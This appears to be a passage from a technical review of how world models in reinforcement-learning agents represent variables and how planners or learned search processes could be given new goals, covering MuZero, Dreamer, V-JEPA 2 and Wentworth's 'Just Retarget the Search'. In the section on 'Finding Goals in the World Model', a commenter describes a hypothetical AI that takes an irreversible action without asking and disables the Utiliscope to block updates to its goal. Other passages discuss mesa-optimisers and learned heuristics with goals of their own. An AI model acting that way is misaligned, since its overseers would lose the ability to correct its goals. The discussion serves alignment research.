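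The admission experiments used the Dreamer-type model and artificial images described earlier, with four slowly changing variables and a distracting pattern. Vakalis counted a variable as admitted if a linear probe recovered it clearly better from the frozen model than from two baseline models, one trained only to reconstruct images and the other trained with prediction targets shuffled among the examples. In a version with two variables, shuffling reduced the probe's R² to −0.04, slightly worse than always guessing the average. The distracting pattern remained readable, with an R² of 0.395, so the encoder was still working. The variables had therefore entered the latent state because the targets referred to them, not because of the extra training itself.

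Arithmetic helps to explain the finding, described earlier, that the model took in one variable for each independent prediction it had to make. If the four variables are a, b, c and d, a model that has to predict a + b can store just the sum. If it also has to predict a − b, it must store enough information to determine both variables, because adding the two targets gives 2a and subtracting them gives 2b. A third target of 2a + 2b would require no more information, since it is twice the first.

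The number of independent targets is called their rank. If L is the list of variables and each target is a weighted sum of them, the rank is

rank( UᵀΣU )

where the matrix U contains the weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of L, which records how the variables vary together in the training data. A variable that never changes in the data adds nothing to the rank, even if a target mentions it.

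This arithmetic limits what the targets can force into the latent state, but a network could still learn more, for example from the images. The networks in Vakalis's experiments did not learn more. The match also held when the targets went through the part of the model that predicts values. Averaged over three training runs, the R² for all four variables together was 0.110, 0.272, 0.469 and 0.545 for ranks one to four. In one run with two targets, the network appeared to learn an extra variable under some thresholds.

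In all these experiments, the training procedure added the errors into a single number. How much the model learned depended on how many different predictions contributed to that number, so an agent that has to predict values for several goals can learn more about the world than one with a single goal. As in the vase example, the extra goals still have to involve the things we want the agent to represent. In another test, Vakalis made the reward depend on the distracting pattern, and the latent state then encoded the pattern with an R² of 0.874.

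Self-supervised models can also fail to represent a variable. In a separate environment, Vakalis varied how strongly a fluctuating signal carried over from one moment to the next. This strength can't be read from a single frame, but it can be estimated from the products of successive readings, with an R² of 0.81. In five models trained only to predict the next observation, probes for the strength scored no better than shuffled controls at any location Vakalis tested, while probes for quantities known to be present scored between 0.85 and 1.0.

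The model probably left the variable out because tracking it would have reduced the total prediction error by only about 0.3%, according to Vakalis's calculation. When the same kind of model also had to predict the variable directly, a probe recovered it with an R² of 0.78 in one training run. A second run memorised the training episodes until Vakalis gave the extra prediction ten times as much weight. Vakalis describes the analysis as exploratory, and it covers only one environment, but it shows that a model trained without any reward can leave out a variable that it could have learned from its data. A model might also leave out a vase that fills only a few pixels, because tracking the vase would barely reduce its prediction error.

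To study assignment, Vakalis made one variable available both in individual frames and, less directly, in how the environment responded to known inputs over time. After training, Vakalis froze the model and replaced one of these sources with data from another episode. If the probe's reading collapsed, the model had been relying on that source. Vakalis had predicted that the model would rely on whichever source raised training error more when removed. The prediction failed, because the model used the individual frames in both settings, including the one where removing the responses raised the error more. The model could have used the responses, since one trained without the frame information learned the variable from them with an R² of 0.90.

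The source matters to an overseer because a probe whose reading of the vase depends on the current camera image may fail as soon as the vase is out of view. The source can also differ between models trained the same way. Vakalis repeated the same training 20 times at a setting where the less direct source was just beginning to register, and the probe detected the variable from that source in nine runs. An engineer therefore can't inspect one trained model and assume that another from the same training process represents things the same way.

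These experiments used small models and artificial environments, and Vakalis does not claim that the results extend to natural images.

### Edits to a value function's input

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies a network that learned only to estimate future reward. The network was part of an agent trained on the survival game Crafter with a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses no explicit world model. The game gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. It also adds 0.1 for each point of health gained and subtracts 0.1 for each point lost.

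The researchers edited the agent's observation rather than its activations. They changed one or more features, kept the rest of the scene fixed and compared the network's value estimates. Before each test, they used the game's rules to decide which version should have the highest value. They then counted how often the network gave that version its highest estimate.

Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 moments just before the agent collected its first diamond and made versions with and without the diamond and the pickaxe. The network assigned the highest value to the version with both in 95.61% of cases. A similar test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, gave the expected result in 87.67% of cases, and the network valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.31%. It also usually valued nearby water most when the agent was thirsty and in poor health.

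The diamond result would also occur if the network added one bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe. The study also found that extra items in the inventory generally lowered the estimated value, which makes this explanation less likely. The agent has no memory, but its inventory indicates which achievements it has probably completed and so how much reward is left. When the researchers swapped inventories between early and late scenes from the same game, the late inventory lowered the value of both scenes in 89.1% of cases.

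Because of the inventory effect, the edits also could not show whether the network had learned that collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe. The network typically assigned a lower value to a scene with stone if the agent had the pickaxe, but it may still have learned the rule, because the pickaxe also signalled that there was less reward to come.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the network contains an implicit world model. Their evidence shows that its estimates depend on several rules of the game, but a goal-agnostic model would provide much more. The network outputs a single number, so an edit can reveal only distinctions that affect expected reward. If Crafter contained a worthless vase, breaking it should leave the value unchanged, whether or not the network represented the vase internally. The tests also don't measure whether the network predicts what will happen next. It could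 estimate that a scene is worth more with a pickaxe without predicting that the diamond will move into the inventory and leave a gap in the rock.

The estimates are also tied to one set of rewards. In 69% of games, the agent ended its run by walking into lava, which avoided losing reward as its health slowly fell. To stop this behaviour, the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying and trained another agent for 10 billion steps. Lava had the same effect on both agents, so a planner with a goal-agnostic model could have kept its predictions about lava and applied the new penalty to them.

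### When a probe fails

If a probe for the vase fails, the model may not represent the vase, or it may have a representation that the probe cannot read. These two cases are easy to confuse, as work on Othello-GPT shows. Li and colleagues' linear probes for black and white discs had error rates above 20% in every layer, little better than on a random network. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes on the same network to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

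The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour, which the network did not store directly. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe can add multiples of m and t but can't multiply them, so it can't work out the colour from these two numbers. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which explains why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded.

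A probe can also miss a variable by reading the wrong part of a model's state. The latent state in Vakalis's Dreamer-type model has two parts, and when training allowed predictions to use both, the model kept the required variables in one and the distracting pattern in the other. A probe of the second part alone would have missed the variables. In another experiment, a source of information improved the model's predictions even though its information about the variable was too weak or too scattered for a linear probe to pass the chosen threshold.

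A probe's failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the information if several kinds of probe fail throughout the model while control probes succeed. Vakalis had such evidence for the signal-strength variable, but still described the result as a failure of the tested probes, not as proof that the information was missing.

An overseer therefore shouldn't treat a failed probe as proof that an AI is ignorant of something. Either explanation is an obstacle for an engineer who wants to give the agent a goal about the vase, because the goal has no known variable to refer to. If the variable is present in another form, a better probe may find it. If it is absent, the model needs further training with a signal that makes the vase worth representing.

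## Giving an agent with an explicit planner a new goal

Suppose a probe has found a variable for the vase in the delivery robot's model, and the owner now wants the robot to protect the vase. If the designers built the model and the planner as separate components, an engineer at least knows where the goal enters the calculation. But the planner also relies on other learned components, and training for the old goal has affected most of them.

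### MuZero's parts and losses

MuZero divides its model into three learned functions. The representation function produces the hidden state, and the dynamics function updates that state for a possible action and predicts the reward. The prediction function outputs the value and a policy prior (a learned guess at good actions).

MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures over many simulations. Each simulation starts at the current hidden state and follows one action after another until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree. The value function estimates what that state is worth, and the search uses the estimate to revise its scores for the actions that led there. At each state in the tree, the search picks the action a with the highest

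Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the action's average value so far, P(a) is its probability under the policy prior, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it from this state, N is the total of these counts over all actions, and c is nearly constant. The second term favours actions with high prior probability and shrinks as the search tries them. When the simulations end, MuZero chooses its real action according to how often the search tried each one.

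Training reduces the sum of three losses. The reward loss compares predicted rewards with observed ones. The value loss compares the predicted value with the final result in board games, and with the rewards of the next few steps plus the search's estimate of later rewards in Atari games. The policy loss compares the prior with the share of the search's tries that went to each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained all three functions together on this sum, so the goal shaped the hidden state and its dynamics as well as the outputs.

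The policy loss also trains the prior to match the results of planning. MuZero normally used 50 simulations per search in Atari games, but it played well even with one, which means choosing moves from the prior alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the prior had absorbed the benefits of search. Much of MuZero's skill is therefore in the prior, which is specific to the old goal.

### Replacing the goal

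The first step is to replace the reward predictor. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) does this by computing the new reward for each stored observation and training a new predictor on those rewards. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) uses a similar method for a planner with a self-supervised model, fitting a small "reward head" to the outputs of a frozen encoder. Both methods need examples with known rewards and a latent state that contains the information the new reward depends on.

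Some agents also predict whether the task will continue after each step. If the delivery robot's model has learned that delivery ends the task, a planner that uses this prediction can't plan a return trip to the depot. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) replaces this predictor along with the reward.

The second step is to discard or relearn the value function. In the earlier example, the short route breaks the vase and had a value of 0.9 under the old goal, while the long route had a value of 0.729. The new goal subtracts 1 at delivery if the vase is broken. Suppose the model tracks the vase and the new reward predictor is correct, but the engineer keeps the old value function. A planner that looks one move ahead finds no reward on either route, so it compares them by their old values and picks the short one. A planner that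 looks two moves ahead reaches the delivery on the short route, finds a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, and picks the long route instead. The old value function leads to bad choices when the consequences that matter for the new goal lie beyond the planner's search depth.

The engineer also needs to relearn the policy prior. Suppose the engineer has relearned the values, so the short route correctly scores 0, and that untried actions also start at 0. If the old prior gives the short route a probability of 0.98 and the long route 0.02, the formula keeps the search on the short route until 0.98 / (1 + N) falls below 0.02, which takes about 49 simulations. With a budget of 50, the search tries the long route once, and a robot that chooses in proportion to the number of tries breaks the vase 98% of the time. The engineer can prevent this by giving all actions equal probability and then training a new prior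 on the results of new searches.

MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero, reruns the search on old games to produce fresh value and policy targets. An engineer who had relabelled the rewards could use the same technique to relearn the value function and policy from stored experience.

The fourth step is to plan again, either by running the search or by training a new policy on imagined rollouts. The last is to check the resulting behaviour in the real environment, especially where the old and new goals require different actions, because a plan with a high predicted return can still perform badly. In *JEPA-TTT*, after the environment's dynamics changed, a frozen model predicted a higher return for a plan that performed worse. Updating the dynamics predictor corrected the ranking, with the encoder and reward head unchanged. A new goal can expose similar errors even in an unchanged environment,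 because it may send the agent to places that the model's training data barely covered.

| Part | What remains of the old goal | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Search procedure | At most, settings tuned for the old task | Keep |
| Encoder | The choice of which features to keep, if reward or value trained it | Keep if it represents what the new goal refers to |
| Dynamics function | Better accuracy for the old agent's usual behaviour, and any features the encoder left out | Keep, but test on new behaviour |
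| Reward predictor | The old reward | Replace |
| End-of-task predictor | The old stopping condition | Replace if the condition has changed |
| Value function | Long-term value under the old reward | Discard or relearn |
| Policy prior | Actions that served the old goal | Discard or relearn |
| Stored experience | Old reward labels and search results, from places the old agent went | Relabel, and add new experience |

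An engineer can replace the reward predictor, value function and policy prior without changing the world model. Problems in the encoder and dynamics function are harder to fix. A value-equivalent model guarantees correct planning only for new goals that meet the span criterion.

### MuZero's model away from its usual behaviour

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far a planner can rely on MuZero's model. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without chance events, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

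They measured the model's error in predicting the total discounted reward for a sequence of actions. When the actions came from the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew as the sequences got longer. They tested sequences of up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and up to five in Breakout, the same lengths the agents used in training. Even at these lengths, the models were not fully value-equivalent for the policy that had collected their data.

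The researchers then tried every possible eight-action sequence in Cart Pole and every possible four-action sequence in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

In another test, they used models from early in training to evaluate the same agents' later policies. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, so an evaluation with an early model could fail to show that a later policy was better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may have been too few to reveal differences in reward.

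Finally, He and colleagues tested whether the model could support planning without the policy prior or the value network, either of which could make up for a poor model. They gave every action equal prior probability and replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts inside the model. In Cart Pole, the search had some success but did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

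With the prior restored, planning in the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with a perfect model did, but it did not beat the prior in Breakout. In Cart Pole, simulations that followed the prior also had smaller errors than simulations that gave all actions equal probability. He and colleagues conclude that the prior both speeds up the search and keeps it among actions for which the model is more accurate.

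The Breakout failure is harder to interpret than the one in Lunar Lander. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout, removing the prior hurt planning more with the learned model than with the perfect one. The difficulty of searching without guidance may therefore explain part of the Breakout failure.

These results suggest a dilemma for an engineer with a new goal. Keeping the old prior biases the search towards actions that served the old goal, as in the example with 50 simulations. Removing the prior lets the search explore actions whose outcomes the model predicts poorly, and the search may then pick a plan because the model overestimates its value.

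This is an inference, because He and colleagues never changed the goal. They measured errors in predictions of the old reward, and a new reward might depend on things the model predicts better or worse. If the new goal calls for similar behaviour, the old prior may still be useful. The models they tested were also small, and each was trained on one task. He and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to agents with additional training losses.

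A MuZero model also seems to support much more search than it had in training. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to ten seconds per move, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds in training, and it still matched a search that used the true rules. They did not change the prior or the goal, so this result is compatible with the later result.

### Models learned before the task

An agent that learns its world model before receiving a task has no old value function or prior to remove. Sekar and colleagues built such an agent, Plan2Explore, on top of Dreamer. An ensemble of five small networks predicted features of the next camera image, and the agent received a reward for going where their predictions disagreed. Disagreement usually means the model has had too little data from that part of the environment, so the agent kept collecting what its model lacked. Afterwards, the researchers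 supplied a reward function and trained a new policy entirely on imagined rollouts.

Across 20 simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore's policies scored 564 on average without practice at the task. Dreamer, which had received the task's reward throughout training, scored 695, and a version that explored at random scored 342. The results varied widely by task. Plan2Explore beat Dreamer by 433 to 337 at making a one-legged robot hop, but lost by 183 to 921 at making a four-legged one walk.

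Sekar and colleagues also gave new goals to a Dreamer agent that had collected all its data while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward. They trained new policies in its world model for running backward and for flipping in either direction. The Dreamer agent did about as well on these tasks as an agent that had explored at random, and Plan2Explore did better on all three.

Dreamer's model may still have represented everything about the cheetah's body that these tasks required. The problem was more likely the data, because an agent rewarded for running forward rarely does anything else. A self-supervised loss therefore doesn't make a model goal-agnostic if the data came from an agent pursuing a single goal.

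A larger comparison supports the idea that data matters. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 exploration rewards, which affected the world model only through the experience the agent collected. On 25 control tasks where agents read the robot's state directly, many of the resulting agents matched one trained with the task reward. In Craftax, a fast version of Crafter, the best exploring agent learning from images scored only 51% as high as one trained with the task reward. Crafting a tool there can require a long sequence of earlier steps, which an exploring agent may never complete.

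Some practice at the new task helped a lot. The researchers kept the world model and stored experience but reset the reward predictor, value function and policy. After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, the best agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that had learned everything from scratch. The agent that started from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps to match that score. The task reward also trained the world model during practice, so the final score doesn't measure the original model alone.

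More planning inside an imperfect model can do harm. In Craftax, Keller and colleagues varied how long a new policy trained on imagined rollouts before it practised in the real game. With 50,000 updates instead of 5,000, the policy did better at first but then learned less from real practice. With 500,000, its initial performance stopped improving and its later learning became significantly worse. They suggest that the policy had become committed to what the model had captured about familiar situations. A policy trained for a new goal should therefore get real feedback early.

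Tamassia and colleagues instead designed their model to make the goal easy to replace. It resembles DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, but has to predict a few named variables, such as the agent's coordinates, and compute the reward from those alone. The rest of the latent state holds whatever else the agent needs to predict and act, such as which way it is facing. An engineer can change the goal by writing a new formula over the named variables, without relabeling any stored data.

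The model was trained to reach one location in grid and 3D environments, or to push boxes to one set of targets in Sokoban, and the goals were then moved to the opposite side. Planning by tree search with the new formula succeeded in 75.6% of trials, close to 79.3% for the same search with a perfect simulator. The short search budget seems to have limited performance here more than the model did. In the hardest task of the larger 3D environment, where the goal was far away, planning with the learned model never succeeded.

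Training a new policy in imagination worked almost immediately in all five environments when the named variables had correct labels throughout training. DreamerV3 adapted in only one, even though it received relabelled rewards. In two of the others, it had failed to learn the original task, so those two failures are weak evidence about its ability to adapt to a new goal.

The method does not extend to goals outside the chosen vocabulary. Tamassia and colleagues note that the latent state may contain useful information about other properties, but the engineer can't refer to those properties in the formula. If the delivery robot's designers had named only its position, the owner could move the office but couldn't tell the robot to protect the vase.

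### Planning towards an image

A planner can also work without a reward predictor. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of footage to predict the representations of hidden parts of a video. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how a robot arm's actions change those representations. They trained this network on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating robot arms, with no rewards and no labels showing which task was being done or whether it succeeded.

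A person sets a goal by supplying an image of the desired result. The planner samples many actions, predicts the representation each would lead to, and measures how far that representation is from the goal image's. It then samples new actions similar to the best ones and repeats these steps. The robot carries out the chosen action, takes a new image and plans again.

The researchers tested this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded actions and had been trained further on data from the same kind of arm. Each success rate is the average of ten trials in each laboratory.

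| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The same network handled all these goals without retraining. It is much closer to what retargeting needs than a model trained on one game's rewards, but people still did some of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the robot three images in sequence, showing the object in its grip, near the target and in its final place. In a timed comparison with another world model, the planner looked only one action ahead. Assran and colleagues report that prediction errors build up over longer plans, and that they had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

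The researchers also limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were unusual in the training data. Like MuZero's policy prior, this limit keeps the planner where the model is more reliable, but unlike the prior, it doesn't favour one goal over another.

Images are a restrictive way to state a goal, and Assran and colleagues would like to use language instead. An owner who wants the robot to protect a vase could include the intact vase in the goal image, but the encoder's representation would determine how much the vase counts relative to everything else in the picture. If the vase is out of view, breaking it doesn't change the planner's distance to the goal.

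### A target inside the model

The online essay *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes deriving an AI's goal from its knowledge of a person, the operator. The AI would be an advanced successor to EfficientZero (a version of MuZero that learns from less data), but with a world model trained only to predict observations. A hard-coded search would look for actions whose predicted outcomes score highly on a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. This function should represent what the operator wants.

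To find it, the proposal uses two programs that nobody has yet built for a realistic world model. The "Agentometer" looks for parts of the model that behave like agents and, together with a program that recognises the operator, estimates the operator's policy. The "Utiliscope" then works out which utility functions would make sense of that policy. It gives each candidate function U a weight proportional to

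2^(−K(U)) / p(U)

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U, and p(U) is the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do better than the operator's policy by the standard of U. The formula favours simple goals that the operator is unusually good at achieving.

Suppose the operator always walks around a vase on the way to the office. If the goal is just to arrive quickly, perhaps one random policy in ten does better than the operator. If the goal is also to avoid breaking the vase, perhaps one in a thousand does. Stating the second goal takes, say, three more bits, which divides its weight by eight. The relative weights are then 10 for the first goal and 1,000 / 8 = 125 for the second, so the second is much more likely.

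The proposal defines utility functions over sequences of latent states, so this calculation requires those states to include the vase. Otherwise, the operator's detour looks like a mistake. The model also has to contain a representation of the operator that engineers can locate and replace with other policies. According to the essay, it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations in a neural-network world model.

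The predictions also have to stay accurate when engineers make this replacement. Calculating p(U) means predicting what would happen if the operator followed a random policy, which is far from anything in the training data. Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's predictions were less accurate for unlikely actions, though a model trained to predict observations might do better.

Commenters on the essay raised problems with the target. One pointed out that simplicity alone cannot separate what an imperfect person wants from how they pursue it. A co-author replied that the extra assumption of competence, which enters through p(U), is meant to solve this.

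Another commenter described an AI that gives a 60% chance that humans want some irreversible action, worth 100 if they want it and −100 if they don't. Averaged over that uncertainty, acting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, and refraining is worth −20. If the AI treats this average as its final goal, it will still use these values after humans answer, so asking first and obeying is worth only 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4. It would therefore act without asking, and might disable the Utiliscope to prevent updates. The commenter hoped to avoid this by pointing the search at a world-model concept whose content can change as the AI learns.

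The search in *Finding Goals in the World Model* would also need learned heuristics to run fast enough. These would be trained to predict the output of the hard-coded search. They would play the same role as MuZero's policy prior and would need retraining whenever the estimate of the operator's goal changed. The essay warns that they could also become optimisers with goals of their own. One of its authors later came to see this kind of failure as the proposal's main problem. Another came to doubt that advanced AI would have a hard-coded search, and expected a powerful search to arise inside a single trained network instead.

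## Retargeting a search process that training produced

When training produces a powerful search inside a single network, no programmer has decided where the search happens or where it takes in its goal. An engineer who wants to change the goal has to find both places. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed a procedure for this called "Just Retarget the Search".

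Wentworth noticed that people who propose elaborate alignment schemes often add that the scheme would work better with good interpretability tools. He argued that engineers with tools that good could align the AI directly, without the scheme.

### The procedure and its assumptions

The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the thing it should aim at, such as human values, corrigibility or what the user intends.
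2. Find the internal search process that produces the AI's plans.
3. Rewire that process, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that achieve the concept from step 1.

Step 1 assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the AI has learned a concept that would make a good target. Step 2 assumes that training has produced a search that can accept different goals. This assumption comes from an earlier argument that a trained model may itself be an optimiser with its own goal (a mesa-optimiser).

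Wentworth argues that if both assumptions hold, the procedure eliminates the inner alignment problem, which is that a trained system may end up with a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. It does so because the engineer overwrites whatever goal training produced. The procedure doesn't solve the outer alignment problem, which is to choose a goal that is safe to pursue. Wentworth still counts this as progress because he thinks other schemes tend to move the hard part of the problem elsewhere without removing it.

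*Natural abstractions*, an entry in a review of alignment research, describes the strategy as finding the components of an AI that work like a utility function and replacing calls to them with calls to the user's values, expressed in abstractions the AI already has.

Wentworth thought step 1 would probably involve writing the target in the AI's own conceptual language rather than picking a concept from a list. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values". Engineers would also need to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when it was only partly formed, so that a misaligned AI did not emerge before they acted. He did not think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The target could also lose its clear meaning if the AI revised its basic concepts as it learned.

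Either assumption could fail. Wentworth replied that such a failure would probably damage the rival schemes too, and that an AI without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The second point is about catastrophic danger, since a delivery robot with no general search can still do minor harm, such as breaking a vase.

One commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* pointed out that engineers who could detect the search and its goal, but not change them, could restart training with different settings until the right goal appeared. Another noted that the idea also works when programmers write the search themselves, as in the agents with explicit planners. Engineers would then find concepts in the world model and set their values by hand. This commenter warned that a young AI might not have learned the right concepts yet, and that its own intentions might be especially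 hard to find, because engineers can't show a network a picture of an intention the way they can show it pictures of a vase to see which neurons respond.

### General-purpose search

Wentworth defines a general-purpose search process as one that takes a goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that scores well on it. The process can work in any way, and it does not have to solve every possible problem. He wrote a follow-up to explain this because many readers had understood "search" more narrowly, as generating complete plans and throwing away the bad ones.

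People planning a trip to the grocery store rarely compare complete plans. If they are short of time, they look for a gap in the calendar, choose a shop near where they will be, and leave the exact route for later. They also break problems into smaller ones. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can go through Sacramento, and finding a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento is the same type of problem. A search that accepts any start and destination can therefore call itself to solve the smaller problem.

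Efficient search also needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb that direct it towards promising options. A standard example is the route-finding algorithm A*. At each step, it continues from the place n with the lowest

g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of getting from the start to n, and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. A good heuristic saves the algorithm from exploring places that lead away from the destination.

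A general method for producing heuristics is to relax the problem by dropping some of its constraints, then solve the easier version. In a maze, if you ignore the walls, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line. From the point (0, 0), an exit at (3, 4) is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units away. If the exit moves to (6, 8), the same formula gives 10. Putting the walls back can't shorten the path, so the estimate is never too high, and with such an estimate A* always finds a shortest path.

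Wentworth claims that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, because different goals in the same environment are subject to the same constraints. For example, a busy person should first look for a gap in the calendar whether they are planning a holiday or a workout. A search can also save solutions to problems that recur across many goals.

He expects training to produce such a search because training tends to find compact solutions. If a solution uses only some of a network's weights, the others can take any value, so many more settings of the weights implement it. One search that handles many problems uses fewer weights than a separate method for each. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* adds an argument from learning. An AI that discovers a new cause of something it wants has also discovered a new subgoal. To act on the discovery at once, it must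 already be able to plan for goals it has never had.

Wentworth's compactness argument is about systems trained on a wide variety of problems. It gives much less reason to expect a general search in an agent trained only to deliver parcels.

### The exchange with Rohin Shah

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, agreed in the comments that retargeting was a baseline worth considering, but he preferred the more elaborate schemes. They do not need the AI to contain a retargetable search, which he thought the systems that matter would probably lack. They can also benefit from interpretability tools that are too weak for retargeting. One such scheme is debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a judge. A debater that can only show which neurons are active could still point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens.

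Wentworth accepted that these were the main points of disagreement. Shah then argued that search takes more computation than heuristics. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might examine ten, or a million, and choose the best, but then the outcome depends mostly on which plans it comes up with, so changing the goal used for the final choice may not help much. If all ten plans the delivery robot considers are variations on the short route, it will break the vase whichever one it picks.

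Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to have brute-force search in mind, and pointed to A* as an alternative. Shah answered that an engineer who retargeted A* would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and might have no idea how to write the new heuristic even if they knew exactly what the goal should be. Wentworth responded that relaxation produces heuristics automatically, and that many of them would suit a wide range of goals, as straight-line distance does in a maze.

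Shah then asked which of two designs Wentworth was imagining. In one, the whole AI is a search that plans for a single built-in goal. Since it never plans for anything else, Shah saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with goal-specific heuristics that make it more efficient. In the other design, the AI has a search subroutine, and other parts of the network decide what it searches for. Those parts then make the important decisions, and retargeting the search might not change those decisions.

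Wentworth had in mind something close to the subroutine. He expected it to generate its own heuristics or use a general library of them, and to set many of its own subgoals by calling itself. Heuristics that suit only one goal would be of little use to a subroutine that receives many different goals.

Shah then asked about the part of the AI that must decide what the search aims at from moment to moment. If engineers could replace that part with a fixed target without crippling the AI, why would training not have done the same, with reward as the target? Wentworth answered that engineers should change only the outermost call to the search, which all the other calls serve. Suppose the robot's search begins with the goal of delivering a parcel and calls itself to find a way through a door. If an engineer replaced every goal with "protect the vase", the robot could no longer plan how to open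 the door. Replacing only the delivery goal would leave that ability in place.

Shah agreed that a trained system could plausibly work this way and that his efficiency argument did not clearly apply to it. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, and search to play a smaller role. He also wondered where the AI's concepts would be in such a design, which could further complicate retargeting.

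### Stockfish and competitiveness

Another commenter, Mark Xu, argued that a good optimiser can't easily change goals, using the chess engine Stockfish as his example. Stockfish's search through possible moves would work for any goal, but much of its strength comes from heuristics that estimate whether a move is likely to win and from a precomputed table of endgame positions. Xu imagined retargeting it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, this goal is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain another, but the argument also applies to the goal of finishing the game with as many pawns as possible. Stockfish's heuristics would be misleading for that goal, and someone would probably have to recompute the whole endgame table.

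Stockfish has a perfect world model for both goals, since the rules of chess have not changed. The objection is entirely about heuristics.

Relaxation might produce some heuristics for the new goal, but Xu doubted that they would be as good. Concluding that equally good ones exist requires a further assumption, and finding them would probably take a separate learning process. He also expected specialised methods to multiply an AI's speed, so a general method would fall far behind. He gave the example of sorting a list. Shuffling ten items at random until they are in order takes 10! (about 3.6 million) attempts on average, while quicksort, which exploits the structure of the problem, needs about 24 comparisons.

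Others replied that narrow tasks might favour specialised methods, but that the most dangerous AIs would be general and so would have to handle unfamiliar goals. Xu answered that a general system can still be much better at some things than others. People can build large cubes of iron, but they are far better at pursuing status. An AI trained to manufacture semiconductors would develop specialised tools and predictions for that job. If engineers then pointed it at human values, it would have no comparable tools or predictions for them, and it would struggle to develop any because human values are hard to measure.

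Xu and his opponent still disagreed about how much this would matter. His opponent thought that developers with good enough interpretability tools could probably retarget all the relevant AIs, which would serve human values inefficiently but well enough. Xu thought that even moderate competition from AIs that nobody had retargeted would be a serious problem. He compared the gap to the one between support vector machines, an older machine-learning method, and stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains modern neural networks.

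### Whether there is a goal to replace

Step 2 requires engineers to recognise a search. *Searching for Search* (2022) argues that this is difficult. People can point to clear examples of search algorithms, but when they try to describe the general class, they find that they do not know what "search" is. The range of possible search algorithms seems much larger than the familiar examples suggest.

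Wentworth's annual research update, *The Plan* (2025), still ends its outline with retargeting the search. Most of his work, done with David Lorell, is on natural abstractions, which they see as the main obstacle for a wide range of alignment plans. They illustrate the idea with a box of gas. Collisions between molecules quickly amplify any uncertainty about how each one is moving, so after a short time even a superintelligence could do no better than predict the gas from its total energy, volume and number of molecules. Very different minds that model the gas should therefore arrive at the same summary.

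The example supports step 1 only for concepts that the AI has a use for. Ruthenis accepted the same limit for his own strategy. Wentworth and Lorell also say it is wide open how neural networks come to represent the structure of the world.

One commenter on *The Plan* doubted that the concepts people most want to point at are natural in this sense. Concepts like love and humour may depend on how human minds work, and so may the way people's values develop as they learn and reflect. Another commenter said that an AI built more like a human mind might be more likely to have these concepts, but that this would not make them any easier for engineers to point at.

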